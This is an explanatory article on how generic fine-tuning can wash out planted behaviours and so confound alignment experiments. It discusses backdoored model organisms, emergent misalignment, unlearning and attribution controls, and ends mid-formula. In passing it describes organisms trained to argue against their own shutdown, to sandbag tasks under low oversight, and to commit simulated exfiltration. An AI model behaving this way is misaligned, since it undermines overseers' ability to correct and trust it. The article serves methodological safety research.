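# Generic fine-tuning washout as a confound in alignment intervention experiments

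## How alignment interventions are tested by fine-tuning

Generic fine-tuning washout is the weakening of a language model's trained behaviour by later training that does not target that behaviour. It matters for research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because many experiments in that field train a model further and attribute the change in its behaviour to the content of the training data. If training on almost any text would have weakened the behaviour, that attribution is partly or wholly wrong. Washout is then a confound, a second possible cause that the experiment does not separate from the first.

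### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large number of adjustable values, often billions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, points out that a base model continues a text instead of answering it. Given a question, it may well write another question.

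Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the answers in a dataset of prompts and answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the second model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, adds that DPO generates no new answers during training, which saves work. Reinforcement learning can also use a program to check the outcome, for instance whether code passes its tests.

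Developers run these stages in sequence. The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable outcomes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often OLMo 3 models agreed with users who were wrong across these stages. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate more than doubled after DPO and remained elevated through the last stage. The DPO data included 125,000 pairs in which the preferred answer came from a larger model than the rejected one, a criterion unrelated to sycophancy. Training can therefore change a behaviour that its data do not address.

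Most of the relevant experiments use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) observe in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that researchers use it both to train good behaviour into a model and to deliberately build a misbehaving one.

### Which weights move, and how far

Full-weight fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a fixed weight matrix W₀ becomes

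W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and α scales the update. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the 16.8 million in W₀. Raising the rank brings LoRA closer to full-weight training, according to *LoRA* (2021), in which Hu and colleagues introduced the method.

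The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each update. Each update, called a step, uses a small batch of examples, and the total number of tokens measures the amount of text in the run. These settings determine whether a given dataset changes a model slightly or extensively. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full-weight training on a new task removes an earlier planted behaviour more readily than LoRA does. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), with experiments on the small, old model GPT-2, found that full-weight training can both learn more and forget less than LoRA with a suitable, lower learning rate. The two results need not conflict, because they concern different models and different things to forget. Still, readers can't tell from the word "LoRA" alone in a methods section how much earlier learning a run was likely to disturb.

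### The usual experiment

An intervention experiment begins with a model that has some behaviour of interest, which the researchers have either installed by fine-tuning or found already present. They measure how often the behaviour occurs. Then they apply the intervention, typically fine-tuning on data designed for the purpose, and measure again on the same kind of prompts. They report the difference between the two measurements as the intervention's effect. Careful researchers also check that the model has kept its general abilities.

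In backdoor removal, the behaviour is a backdoor, meaning that it appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues sketched an early test of this type in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). The researcher tags every prompt as either training or deployment, with the deployment tag serving as the trigger. The intervention is to reward helpful and harmless answers under the training tag, and the researcher then measures how often the model gives hostile answers under the deployment tag.

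Misalignment reversal starts from emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with 6,000 examples of insecure code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They then trained the misaligned model on correct answers and scored it every few steps. One set of correct answers was secure code, from the same domain as the bad data, and the other was sound health advice, from a different domain.

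Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge while keeping the rest. The data to be removed form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, who review more than 180 papers, describe the ideal result as the model that developers would have obtained by training only on the retain set. For a large model nobody can afford that retraining, so researchers settle for a pair of tests: the model should fail on the forget set and do as well as before on everything else. Most methods minimise a weighted sum of two losses,

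L = λ_F·L_F + λ_R·L_R

in which L_F rewards forgetting, L_R rewards keeping the rest, and the λ's set the balance. The complete retain set is often out of reach too. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) replaces it with material close to the forgotten topic plus general text such as WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. An unlearning recipe of this sort already contains a good deal of text unrelated to what it removes, which makes it harder to say which ingredient did the work.

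Safety training adds a behaviour rather than removing one. It often aims to make a model refuse dangerous requests. De la Fuente and Conmy examine a more unusual case, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on answers that Anthropic's Claude Opus had written from the standpoint of a philosophy of impermanence. The behaviour test puts the model in simulated scenarios and counts how often it commits murder or exfiltration (smuggling material out of the system), so a lower score means that the training had its intended effect. De la Fuente and Conmy added a capability test, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond, which the original study had not reported. In this kind of experiment, any later training may wash out the good behaviour.

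### Model organisms

A model organism is a model trained to show a known bad behaviour so that researchers can test detection or removal methods on it. The term comes from biology. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares the work to mouse studies, in which scientists recreate a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

Researchers build such stand-ins because misalignment that arises on its own is hard to study. A model that deceives people well would also evade tests for deception, and nobody would know which cases the tests had missed. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a similar reason for using small planted failures: when misalignment arises on its own, researchers don't know the model's true state and cannot hold other influences fixed. In a model organism, they know at least roughly what the misalignment is because someone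 planted it.

Researchers plant a wide range of behaviours in models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five LoRA organisms that misbehave only when the system prompt suggests little oversight. One argues against its own shutdown, and another stops after completing 25 to 60 per cent of a list of tasks. Researchers can also plant bad behaviour less directly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes an organism that was trained only on examples in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer, and then tested on whether it would also confirm wrong answers.

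How well model organisms represent naturally misaligned models is an open question. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* sets out a scale of realism, from models that behave badly because researchers trained or prompted them to, up to models that behave badly even though their developers trained against it. An organism fine-tuned directly on its misbehaviour is at the bottom of this scale. The same post suggests that if a technique like RLHF trained the deception out of every such organism, that would be evidence that deception of this kind is unlikely to arise in practice. This inference assumes that planted behaviour is about as hard to remove as natural behaviour. Behaviour trained in during a short final round of SFT may be much easier to remove, in which case its removal is only weak evidence that the technique works or that such deception is unlikely to arise in practice.

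### Measuring a behaviour

A behaviour rate is the share of test prompts on which the model's output counts as the behaviour. For a backdoor, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, define one rate on prompts that contain the trigger and another on prompts with the trigger removed. A good organism has a high rate with the trigger and a low rate without it. If both rates are high, it has learned to misbehave whether or not the trigger is present. One of their organisms leans towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, so they compare its answers on case descriptions that differ only in the patient's gender. The questions are multiple choice, so the answers are easy to count.

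Free-form answers need a grader, which is now usually another language model. The OpenAI team asked its misaligned models 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score the replies against a written rubric. The scores depend a good deal on how the rubric defines misalignment. This one counted malicious intent to harm or control humans and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a wish for more power alone. The team also read samples of high-scoring replies to check the grader.

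Unlearning studies measure question accuracy, and Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) show in *Unlearning That Lasts* that this measure can be unreliable. A common automatic score, ROUGE-L, counts the words that two texts share in the same order, so it can mark a correct paraphrase as forgotten. They instead used a judge model to check whether each answer was right. They also asked each question in many wordings and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all of them. Asking many wordings instead of one raised measured accuracy on the forget set by up to 43% for models that had supposedly unlearned it.

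A low score on a bad-behaviour test can also come from a model that no longer works. Singh and colleagues tested gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, which runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. In a small Llama model, it cut accuracy on the forget set from 76% to 0%, but accuracy on the retain set also fell from 60.1% to 0%, and the judge never preferred the damaged model's answers to the original's. A gentler method, which adds a retain loss, left the score on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU almost intact, at 57.5% against 59.6%, but the model won only 22% of comparisons with the original, where 50% would be parity, largely because it had begun to repeat single tokens. MMLU can miss this kind of damage because it is scored only on which option the model rates most probable, so the model never has to write a readable sentence.

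Misalignment tests have the same weakness, because an incoherent reply contains no malicious plan. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI therefore resampled incoherent replies. In their reinforcement learning runs, they also used the latest saved version of the model that gave incoherent replies less than 5% of the time.

The damage may even predate the intervention. Wang and colleagues at Northeastern University compared two model organisms that each showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, and found that one answered ordinary chat normally while the other kept repeating itself. Of the eleven earlier studies they tabulated, all reported the rate of the target behaviour, four explicitly reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully reported chat quality.

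Better tests of ability would catch most broken models but not washout, because a model can keep its abilities and lose only a recently trained behaviour. Suppose a backdoor fires on every triggered prompt. Researchers then fine-tune the model on a thousand carefully written honest answers, and the rate drops to 5% with no loss of ability. The honesty of the answers may have caused the drop, or training on any thousand examples may have been enough. Measuring the rate before and after fine-tuning cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers would also need to know how much the rate would drop after training on unrelated text.

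## What a control trained on unrelated text can show

To find out how much a behaviour would have dropped anyway, researchers can train a second copy of the starting model on text unrelated to the behaviour, then test it on the same prompts. This second copy is an attribution control. Ideally it differs from the treated model only in the subject of its training text, with the number of examples, learning rate and other settings held equal.

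### Total, generic and specific effects

Write B(M) for the behaviour rate of a model M on a fixed set of test prompts. The comparison needs three models: the starting model M₀, the treated model M_T, and the model trained on unrelated text, M_G. For an intervention against a behaviour,

total effect = B(M₀) − B(M_T)

generic effect = B(M₀) − B(M_G)

specific effect = B(M_G) − B(M_T)

The total effect is the sum of the generic and specific effects. The generic effect is the change that unrelated text would also have produced, and the specific effect is the remainder, which is attributable to the intervention's content. Washout appears as a positive generic effect. If researchers want to increase a behaviour instead of reducing it, only the signs change.

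In the invented backdoor example, honesty training cut the firing rate from 100% to 5%, a total effect of 95 points. Suppose we fine-tune another copy of the starting model on a thousand cooking recipes, and its backdoor then fires on 40% of triggered prompts. The generic effect is 60 points and the specific effect is 35, so well over half of the apparent success had nothing to do with honesty. If the backdoor had still fired on 90% of triggered prompts after the recipe training, the specific effect would have been 85 points.

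Fine-tuning on unrelated text can also strengthen a bad behaviour, as the rise in sycophancy in the OLMo 3 models suggests. When it does, a simple before-and-after comparison makes a good intervention look weaker than it is.

The share of an effect attributed to the training text's content also depends on which unrelated text the researchers pick. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small Qwen model on maths answers with the final result in a box, then counted how often it boxed its answers to questions outside maths. Training on the examples alone gave a rate of 10.3%. When each answer opened with a sentence stating the rule, the rate was 94.5%. When it opened instead with a neutral filler sentence about the question being one of a larger set, the rate was still 62.5%, which they cannot explain. Measured against that filler, the content of the rule accounts for 32 of the 84 points gained. Measured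 against their weakest filler, which gave 21.5%, it accounts for 73.

One response is to make the control as similar to the treatment as possible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly all its harmful datasets with a control that has the same prompts, domain and format and differs only in the answers. The average shift in misalignment over 104 control runs was close to zero (−0.023), so the harmful answers, rather than the prompts or format, seem responsible for what models learned in the harmful runs. The exception was a Ministral model trained on secure code, which shifted by 0.275 and which the study flags as a possible confound. No other control passed 0.090.

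Another approach keeps the training text but removes the preference signal. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, ran DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then again with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about chance. Yet the changes to the two models' weights had almost the same shape, with concentration measured at 0.053 and 0.055. Without the second run, researchers could easily have mistaken that shape for a sign of preference learning.

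### Attribution and durability

An attribution control trains the model on unrelated text instead of the intervention, to test whether the intervention works better than unrelated text. This is often confused with a durability test, which trains the model on unrelated text after the intervention to see whether the effect lasts. The two can give different answers. A behaviour that any text would have removed may well never return, while the effect of carefully written safety data may beat that of unrelated text by a wide margin and still disappear after training on a few hundred more examples.

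A durability test needs its own correction, because the later training can move the behaviour whether or not the intervention ever took place. Write M′ for a model M after the later training. Then

effect lost = [B(M_T′) − B(M_T)] − [B(M₀′) − B(M₀)]

The first bracket is the rebound in the treated model. The second is the change that the same training causes in a model that never had the intervention. The remaining effect is B(M₀′) − B(M_T′). Since M₀′ is the starting model trained on unrelated text, an attribution control can also serve as M₀′ if the text and settings match.

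Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, trained models with and without the intervention, although their intervention was a direct edit to the weights. One edit removed an internal direction that chat models rely on to refuse harmful requests. In SOLAR-10.7B, it cut refusals from 60% to 4%, and ordinary instruction training then brought them back to 62%. The same training raised refusals in the unedited SOLAR from 60% to 79%. The edited model therefore still refused 17 points less often than the unedited one, so about 30% of the edit's original effect survived even though the refusal rate had returned to about its starting level.

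The correction can also lower an estimate. A second edit shortened answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 60.7. RLHF left the edited models' average almost unchanged, at 59.4 tokens, but shortened the unedited models' answers to 95.9. The gap between them therefore shrank from 47.1 tokens to 36.5, a loss that the edited models' average alone does not show. For the refusal result, the instruction data was not strictly unrelated, because roughly 0.1% of it consisted of refusals.

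Comparing the two models only after the later training shows how much of the effect remains, but not how much the training removed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) makes this comparison between ordinary models and models with weights involved in harmful answers pruned. After training on the same harmless instruction data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.300 for harmfulness without pruning and 0.036 with it. The difference was much smaller for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.224 without pruning and 0.153 with it.

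### Why a fall alone is weak evidence

The case for an attribution control rests on a short argument:

- Researchers installed the behaviour recently.
- Most further updates to the weights erode a recently installed behaviour.
- The intervention is a further update to the weights.
- So a fall in the behaviour after the intervention does not by itself show that the intervention's content mattered.

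Nearly every model organism acquired its behaviour recently. This is less clearly true of behaviours that researchers find in ordinary models, which may go back to pretraining. Recency may also matter less than whether the behaviour is new to the model. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, studied a model trained to obey hidden instructions written in an encoded form. A commenter on their post suggested that a model easily loses a wholly new habit, which doesn't help it on the next dataset, whereas an altered version of something it already knew might last longer. The team then tried a model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal. Generic instruction training cut that belief from 77% to 29%, measured over 48 questions. This loss was large, but smaller than the loss of the hidden-instruction habit.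 The two organisms were built on very different base models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The argument depends on the claim that most updates erode such behaviours, which has exceptions. In the refusal experiment, RLHF barely changed the edited models' average refusal rate, at 7% against 6%. De la Fuente and Conmy put two versions of an aligned Qwen3-32B through the same harmless training. One had learned its good behaviour from SFT alone, and at its worst point it had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model. The other had first trained on documents about the intended behaviour, and it lost at most 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. Still, the results vary too much to predict the generic effect for a new organism with any confidence, which is a reason to measure it each time.

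Fine-tuning always updates a model's weights, unlike a new system prompt, but updates of the same size can have very different effects. Altaf added random numbers to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the model's real post-training update. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%. A control therefore has to train the model on real text, not just move its weights an equal distance.

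Even if the premises hold, the conclusion is only about what a before-and-after measurement can establish. The content of the training text could still have caused the entire change.

### When unrelated text already removes the behaviour

A behaviour rate cannot go below zero, so the specific effect can never be larger than B(M_G), the rate that remains after training on unrelated text. Basani and colleagues trained their hidden-instruction model on 500 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The share of hidden instructions it followed dropped from 81.8% to about 8%, or roughly 14 of 176 test prompts. Honesty training could therefore have beaten Alpaca by at most about 8 points on this model. Equal results for the two would be very weak evidence against honesty training, which might still work well on a behaviour that training on Alpaca does not remove.

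Such an experiment lacks what drug researchers call "assay sensitivity". EFSPI (2024), a European federation of pharmaceutical industry statisticians, quotes an international guideline that defines this as a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial lacks assay sensitivity if every patient on placebo recovers within a week.

Researchers can check for this before running the intervention. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) required in advance that a published organism give misaligned answers at least 15% of the time under the paper's own judge. Below that rate, the researchers reasoned, they could not have supported a claim of strong reduction, and they would not have run the fine-tuning. The organism passed, and later measured 27.9%. This rule protects against a low starting rate. Researchers could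 protect against a floor created by washout by applying the same kind of threshold to the control arm, and shortening the training or finding an organism more resistant to washout if the control fell below it.

Durability tests can be uninformative in much the same way. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares attempts to restore unlearned material by further training. When the learning rate was too low, no model recovered the material, and when it was too high, the models broke. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates, mattered even more, and three of the five settings failed to test anything. Under one of those three, every unlearning method looked perfectly robust, but so did a model that had never seen the material.

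### Whether a working method needs an explanation

A developer who wants to fix one misbehaving model cares mostly about the total effect of a method. If the model keeps its abilities and the improvement lasts, it matters less how much of the effect is generic and how much is specific to the method. Knowing the split could still save money, since recipes are cheaper than a thousand carefully written honest answers.

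The reply is much weaker for experiments on model organisms, because researchers don't need to repair the organism itself. They need to know whether the method would work on some other model, usually a future one whose misalignment nobody planted. *Three types of model organism* describes worst-case organisms, which researchers use to stress-test safety methods in the hope that preventing bad behaviour is strictly harder in the organism than in the real model. An organism that loses its bad behaviour after training on 500 generic examples is very unlikely to meet that condition. The effect of generic training mostly reflects how shallowly the behaviour was planted, and may not carry over to a real case. Effects specific to the method may not carry over either, but they at least come from something aimed at the problem. This is why some builders of model organisms recommend untargeted training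 as a routine baseline.

### Other explanations for a change in behaviour

General capability damage can lower a behaviour rate just as washout does, so researchers need to run ability tests on the control as well as on the treated model. Damage can also make an intervention look durable when it isn't. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers Llama models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. After a short retraining, models trained with two of the unlearning methods regained 27 and 30 points of accuracy. Some other models recovered little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed, so their low recovery is not good evidence of durable unlearning.

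Regression to the base model is one form of washout, in which a behaviour returns to the rate it had before anyone installed it. The aligned Qwen models drifted this way. Their rates of murder and exfiltration in simulated scenarios rose back towards the original model's level, while their scores on science questions recovered. Measuring the base model helps to separate this explanation from others. If a base model misbehaves 40% of the time and an intervention brings its misaligned descendant down to 5%, a return to base cannot account for the drop from 40% to 5%. A match with the base rate can also mislead. The edited SOLAR model ended at 62% refusals, close to the original 60%, but the training also pushed refusals in the unedited model well above that level.

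Surface features of the training text, such as length and format, could also cause a change in behaviour. Basani and colleagues' honesty data consisted largely of brief admissions of error, and after training on it the model became unusually terse and sometimes cut its answers short. If a behaviour takes a few sentences to show, shorter answers alone will lower its measured rate. A control trained on unrelated long answers would not reproduce that drop, so researchers would mistakenly attribute it to the honesty content of the data.

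Researchers can test whether a feature of the text explains the gap between the arms by varying that feature and seeing whether the gap remains. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that training on certain reasoning texts made models more misaligned than training on a control set. The researchers split both sets by sentence complexity, and separately by number of formal expressions, and trained again on each part. Misalignment was 24 to 28 points higher than in the control every time, so neither feature can explain much of the gap.

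### Suppression and erasure

A fall in a behaviour also doesn't show whether training suppressed the behaviour or erased it from the model. A suppressed behaviour no longer appears but can still be recovered from the weights. Whether a behaviour was suppressed or erased is a separate question from what caused the fall, because targeted data and unrelated text can each have either effect.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested three unlearning methods on small two-layer networks that had learned to recognise logical clauses. The structure of every clause was visible in the networks' weights. All three methods stopped the networks from recognising a target clause. Gradient ascent on that clause left the weights encoding it almost unchanged, as did subtracting a task vector, which is the change in weights that comes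 from strengthening the clause. Distillation trained a new network to imitate the old one on the other clauses only, and the new network's weights did not resemble the original encoding. After fine-tuning on the other clauses alone, 46% of the gradient-ascent networks and 83% of the task-vector networks recognised the target clause again, but none of the distilled networks did.

Fine-tuning seems to suppress a language model's behaviours long before it erases them. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mixed English and French and then on English alone. French vanished from its output well within 100 steps, but its internal representations of French began to degrade only after that. Until they did, the model recovered French at once when French text returned to the training data, but recovery was much harder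 afterwards. When an artificial grammar replaced the two languages, the delay before degradation was orders of magnitude longer than the initial suppression. The step counts won't carry over to large models, but if the order of events does, many short fine-tuning interventions probably end while the behaviour is suppressed and not yet erased.

Researchers usually retrain a model to test whether removed knowledge is still in its weights. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains on paragraphs about the removed topic that leave out the answers to the test questions, so the knowledge behind any recovered accuracy must already have been in the weights. If the retraining data contain the removed material, any model will learn something from them, so the test needs a comparison with a model that had not previously been trained on that material. *UNO* (2025) makes that comparison for image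 generators, using 20 of the removed samples and 50 training steps.

An edit can survive training on unrelated text without having erased the information it targeted. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a small model so that it stopped reproducing a memorised secret. The edited model's probability of giving the secret stayed below 0.3% over 50 steps of training on background text, but a single step of training on the secret itself brought it back. Emergent misalignment can persist in a similar way. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested several common remedies, including mixing harmless data into the training and training further afterwards. The models often behaved well on standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad data.

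Conversely, finding an intervention's trace in the weights does not show that it still works. When refusals returned in the models that Glass and colleagues had edited, fine-tuning had undone at most 0.79% of the edit. The models were apparently refusing through a different mechanism.

### Five verdicts

An attribution claim can receive one of five verdicts. A "clear" effect is larger than the noise from the choice of test prompts and, where researchers repeated the training, the variation between runs. The cutoff at half of the total effect is a convention. For durability claims, the verdict depends on the effect that remains after the later training instead of the specific effect. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often alignment studies include such a control, so it is unknown how many would fall into the last row.

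| Verdict | Condition | Invented example, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | The specific effect is clear and makes up at least half of the total | Control 80%, treated 20% |
| Partly holds | The specific effect is clear but makes up less than half of the total, or is clear only in some models or tests | Control 50%, treated 20% |
| Does not hold | The control leaves room for a difference, but there is no clear specific effect | Control 40%, treated 38% |
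| Uninformative because of a floor | The control leaves too little of the behaviour for a difference to show | Control 3%, treated 1% |
| No such control | The study has no copy of the same starting model trained on unrelated text | Control absent, treated 20% |

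## Why unrelated training erodes what a model learned earlier

Washout closely resembles retroactive interference in human memory, in which people remember something less well after they learn something else. To measure how much of the loss came from the content of the later material, psychologists used a control list that works much like an attribution control.

### Interference between lists of words

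In the classic experiment, people memorise pairs of words until they can recall the second word of each pair when shown the first. Psychologists call this the A–B list, where A is the cue and B is the response. One group then learns new responses to the same cues, the A–C list. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* gives the example of MOSS–NORTH followed by MOSS–DAMP. Another group learns a C–D list, in which both words are new, and a third learns no second list. Everyone then sees the original cues and tries to recall the B words.

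In an invented example, people recall 80% of the B words if they learn no second list, 70% if they learn C–D and 45% if they learn A–C. Learning any second list lowers recall by 10 points, which corresponds to the generic effect. Attaching new responses to the old cues lowers it by another 25 points, which corresponds to the specific effect.

Many experiments compare only A–C with C–D, as *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* describes. Generic forgetting from learning any second list is then the same in both arms, so the comparison can't measure it. This forgetting isn't always zero. MacLeod's *Interference theory*, a history of the field, cites a 1964 experiment by McGovern in which memory of A–B was worse after learning a C–D list than after learning no second list.

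Forgetting is usually worse when the new material is similar to the old. In 1920, Edward Robinson had people study four-digit numbers for three minutes and then spend three minutes on a second task. Studying more numbers hurt their recall considerably more than multiplying numbers, memorising consonants or poetry, or reading prose. He concluded that the later material had to be highly similar to cause reliable interference. But no group simply rested, so the experiment could not show how much reading prose, the closest task to rest, reduced recall.

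In 1925, Ernest Skaggs found that even solving algebra problems could impair people's memory for nonsense syllables. Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, builds on results like this to argue that most everyday forgetting is generic, meaning that unrelated mental activity causes it. People forget less of a word list if they sleep after learning it, even though most of what they would have done awake is unrelated to the list. In Wixted's account, a new memory needs time to stabilise, and forming other memories uses up resources needed for this.

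The evidence for this generic cost is weaker in healthy young adults than in other groups. Parra, Zhang and Radvansky (2026), in *Should we all just take 10?*, combined 142 effect sizes from 51 studies that compared quiet rest after learning with a demanding task. The benefit of rest was larger in patients, many of whom had amnesia, than in healthy people, and larger in older adults than in younger ones. Comparing rest with a task also can't show whether the task harmed memory or the rest improved it. This ambiguity doesn't arise with language models, because their weights don't change between training runs, so a model left alone is a true no-treatment control. For the same reason, Wixted's explanation can't account for washout, even if the experimental designs carry over well.

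### Forgotten material that is still there

A person can fail to recall a word that is still in memory. One explanation is response competition, in which someone who has learned to pair cue A with word B, and then with word C, thinks of C when given A, and this blocks B. In support of this, *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021) cites experiments in which recall of the first response fell as people practised the second one more.

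Competition alone does not easily explain an observation that Melton and Irwin made in 1940. As people practised the second list more, they forgot more of the first, yet they gave fewer wrong answers from the second list. Melton and Irwin proposed that practising the second list also unlearned the first. Barnes and Underwood tested this in 1959 by asking for both responses, so that people no longer had to choose between them. Recall of the B words still declined as A–C learning went on. But the B words were not necessarily lost for good, since early experiments found that the interference shrank over the following day or two.

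Relearning is a more sensitive test than recall. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the savings measure in 1885. If a list takes time T₁ to learn at first and T₂ to relearn later, then

savings = (T₁ − T₂) / T₁

Someone who needed 20 minutes to learn a list and 12 minutes to relearn it has savings of 40%, even if they could recall none of it before relearning. Murre and Chessa (2022) prove in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* that, under their assumptions, savings do not depend on how strongly the person first learned the list. Recall probability does depend on it, which can distort comparisons of forgetting rates.

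*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* closely reproduced Ebbinghaus's results, except that savings after 31 days were much lower. It suggests that the modern participant learned more lists in the meantime than Ebbinghaus did and so suffered more interference, but Ebbinghaus left no record to check this against.

### Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen found that a small neural network could forget much more abruptly than people do. French (1999) describes their experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network learned 17 sums involving the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. It then trained on 17 sums involving the number two. Within five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the first set had dropped to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and after 15 the network answered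 none of them correctly.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned information when networks were trained on items one after another. He also found that further learning could make a network worse at distinguishing items it had been trained on from new ones. Together the two papers established that the problem was general, and researchers named it catastrophic forgetting.

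French traces this forgetting to the way a network stores everything in one shared set of weights. Sharing weights lets the network generalise from one example to another, but it also means that learning a new item changes the weights that store old ones. Early remedies mostly made the internal representations of different items overlap less, which reduced forgetting but often made generalisation worse.

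French's review also contains two qualifications that apply to language models. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases of deeper loss. McRae and Hetherington found that interference disappeared when they first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. A pretrained language model has had a lot of similar training, so we should expect it to forget less readily than a network learning sums from scratch.

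The order of training matters too. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8 seconds. When the interval returned to 40 seconds, they relearned it no faster than they had learned the 8-second interval. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. Fine-tuning resembles the first schedule, because researchers usually install a behaviour and then train on something else without mixing the two.

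### Why a step on one task damages another

A short calculation shows how text with no bearing on a behaviour can still erode it. Let θ stand for all the model's weights. Let L_A be the loss on the earlier task, which is low when the model performs the installed behaviour reliably, and let L_B be the loss on the new text. The gradients g_A and g_B point in the directions in which each loss rises fastest. One step of training on B with learning rate η moves the weights by

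δ = −η·g_B

The resulting change in the loss on A is approximately

ΔL_A ≈ g_A·δ + ½·δᵀH_Aδ = −η·(g_A·g_B) + ½·δᵀH_Aδ

H_A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on A, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. For a very small step, the first term dominates, so training on B lowers the loss on A if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they oppose each other. When the texts are unrelated, the dot product may be close to zero, which suggests that training on B should barely change the loss on A.

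It often isn't, because of the second term. If the earlier training brought the model to a minimum of L_A, then g_A is zero there and the first term vanishes whatever the new text is. At a minimum, the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, so ½·δᵀH_Aδ cannot be negative. To second order, a step on B therefore cannot lower the loss on A, and it raises that loss unless it moves the weights only in directions where the loss is flat.

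Take a model with two weights, u and v, and let

L_A = ½(100u² + v²)

L_B = ½[(u − 1)² + (v − 1)²]

The earlier training has left both weights at zero, the minimum of L_A. Training on B pulls both of them towards 1.

| Training on B | Both weights end at | Rise in loss on A | Fall in loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, learning rate 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| One step, learning rate 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.505 | 0.190 |
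| Ten steps, learning rate 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.462 | 0.182 |

Raising the learning rate tenfold makes a single step help B about ten times as much but harm A a hundred times as much. Small steps also add up. After the first one, g_A is no longer zero and the two gradients conflict directly, so the second step does about three times as much harm as the first. Ten small steps end up in nearly the same place as one large step and do nearly as much damage, so a low learning rate protects A only if the run is also short enough to keep the total distance small.

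Direction matters as much as distance. Moving v alone by 0.1 raises the loss on A by only 0.005, while moving u alone by the same amount raises it by 0.5. This explains why two unrelated texts can wash out a behaviour to very different degrees at the same learning rate. It is also the reasoning behind elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. Their method adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

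L = L_B + Σᵢ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

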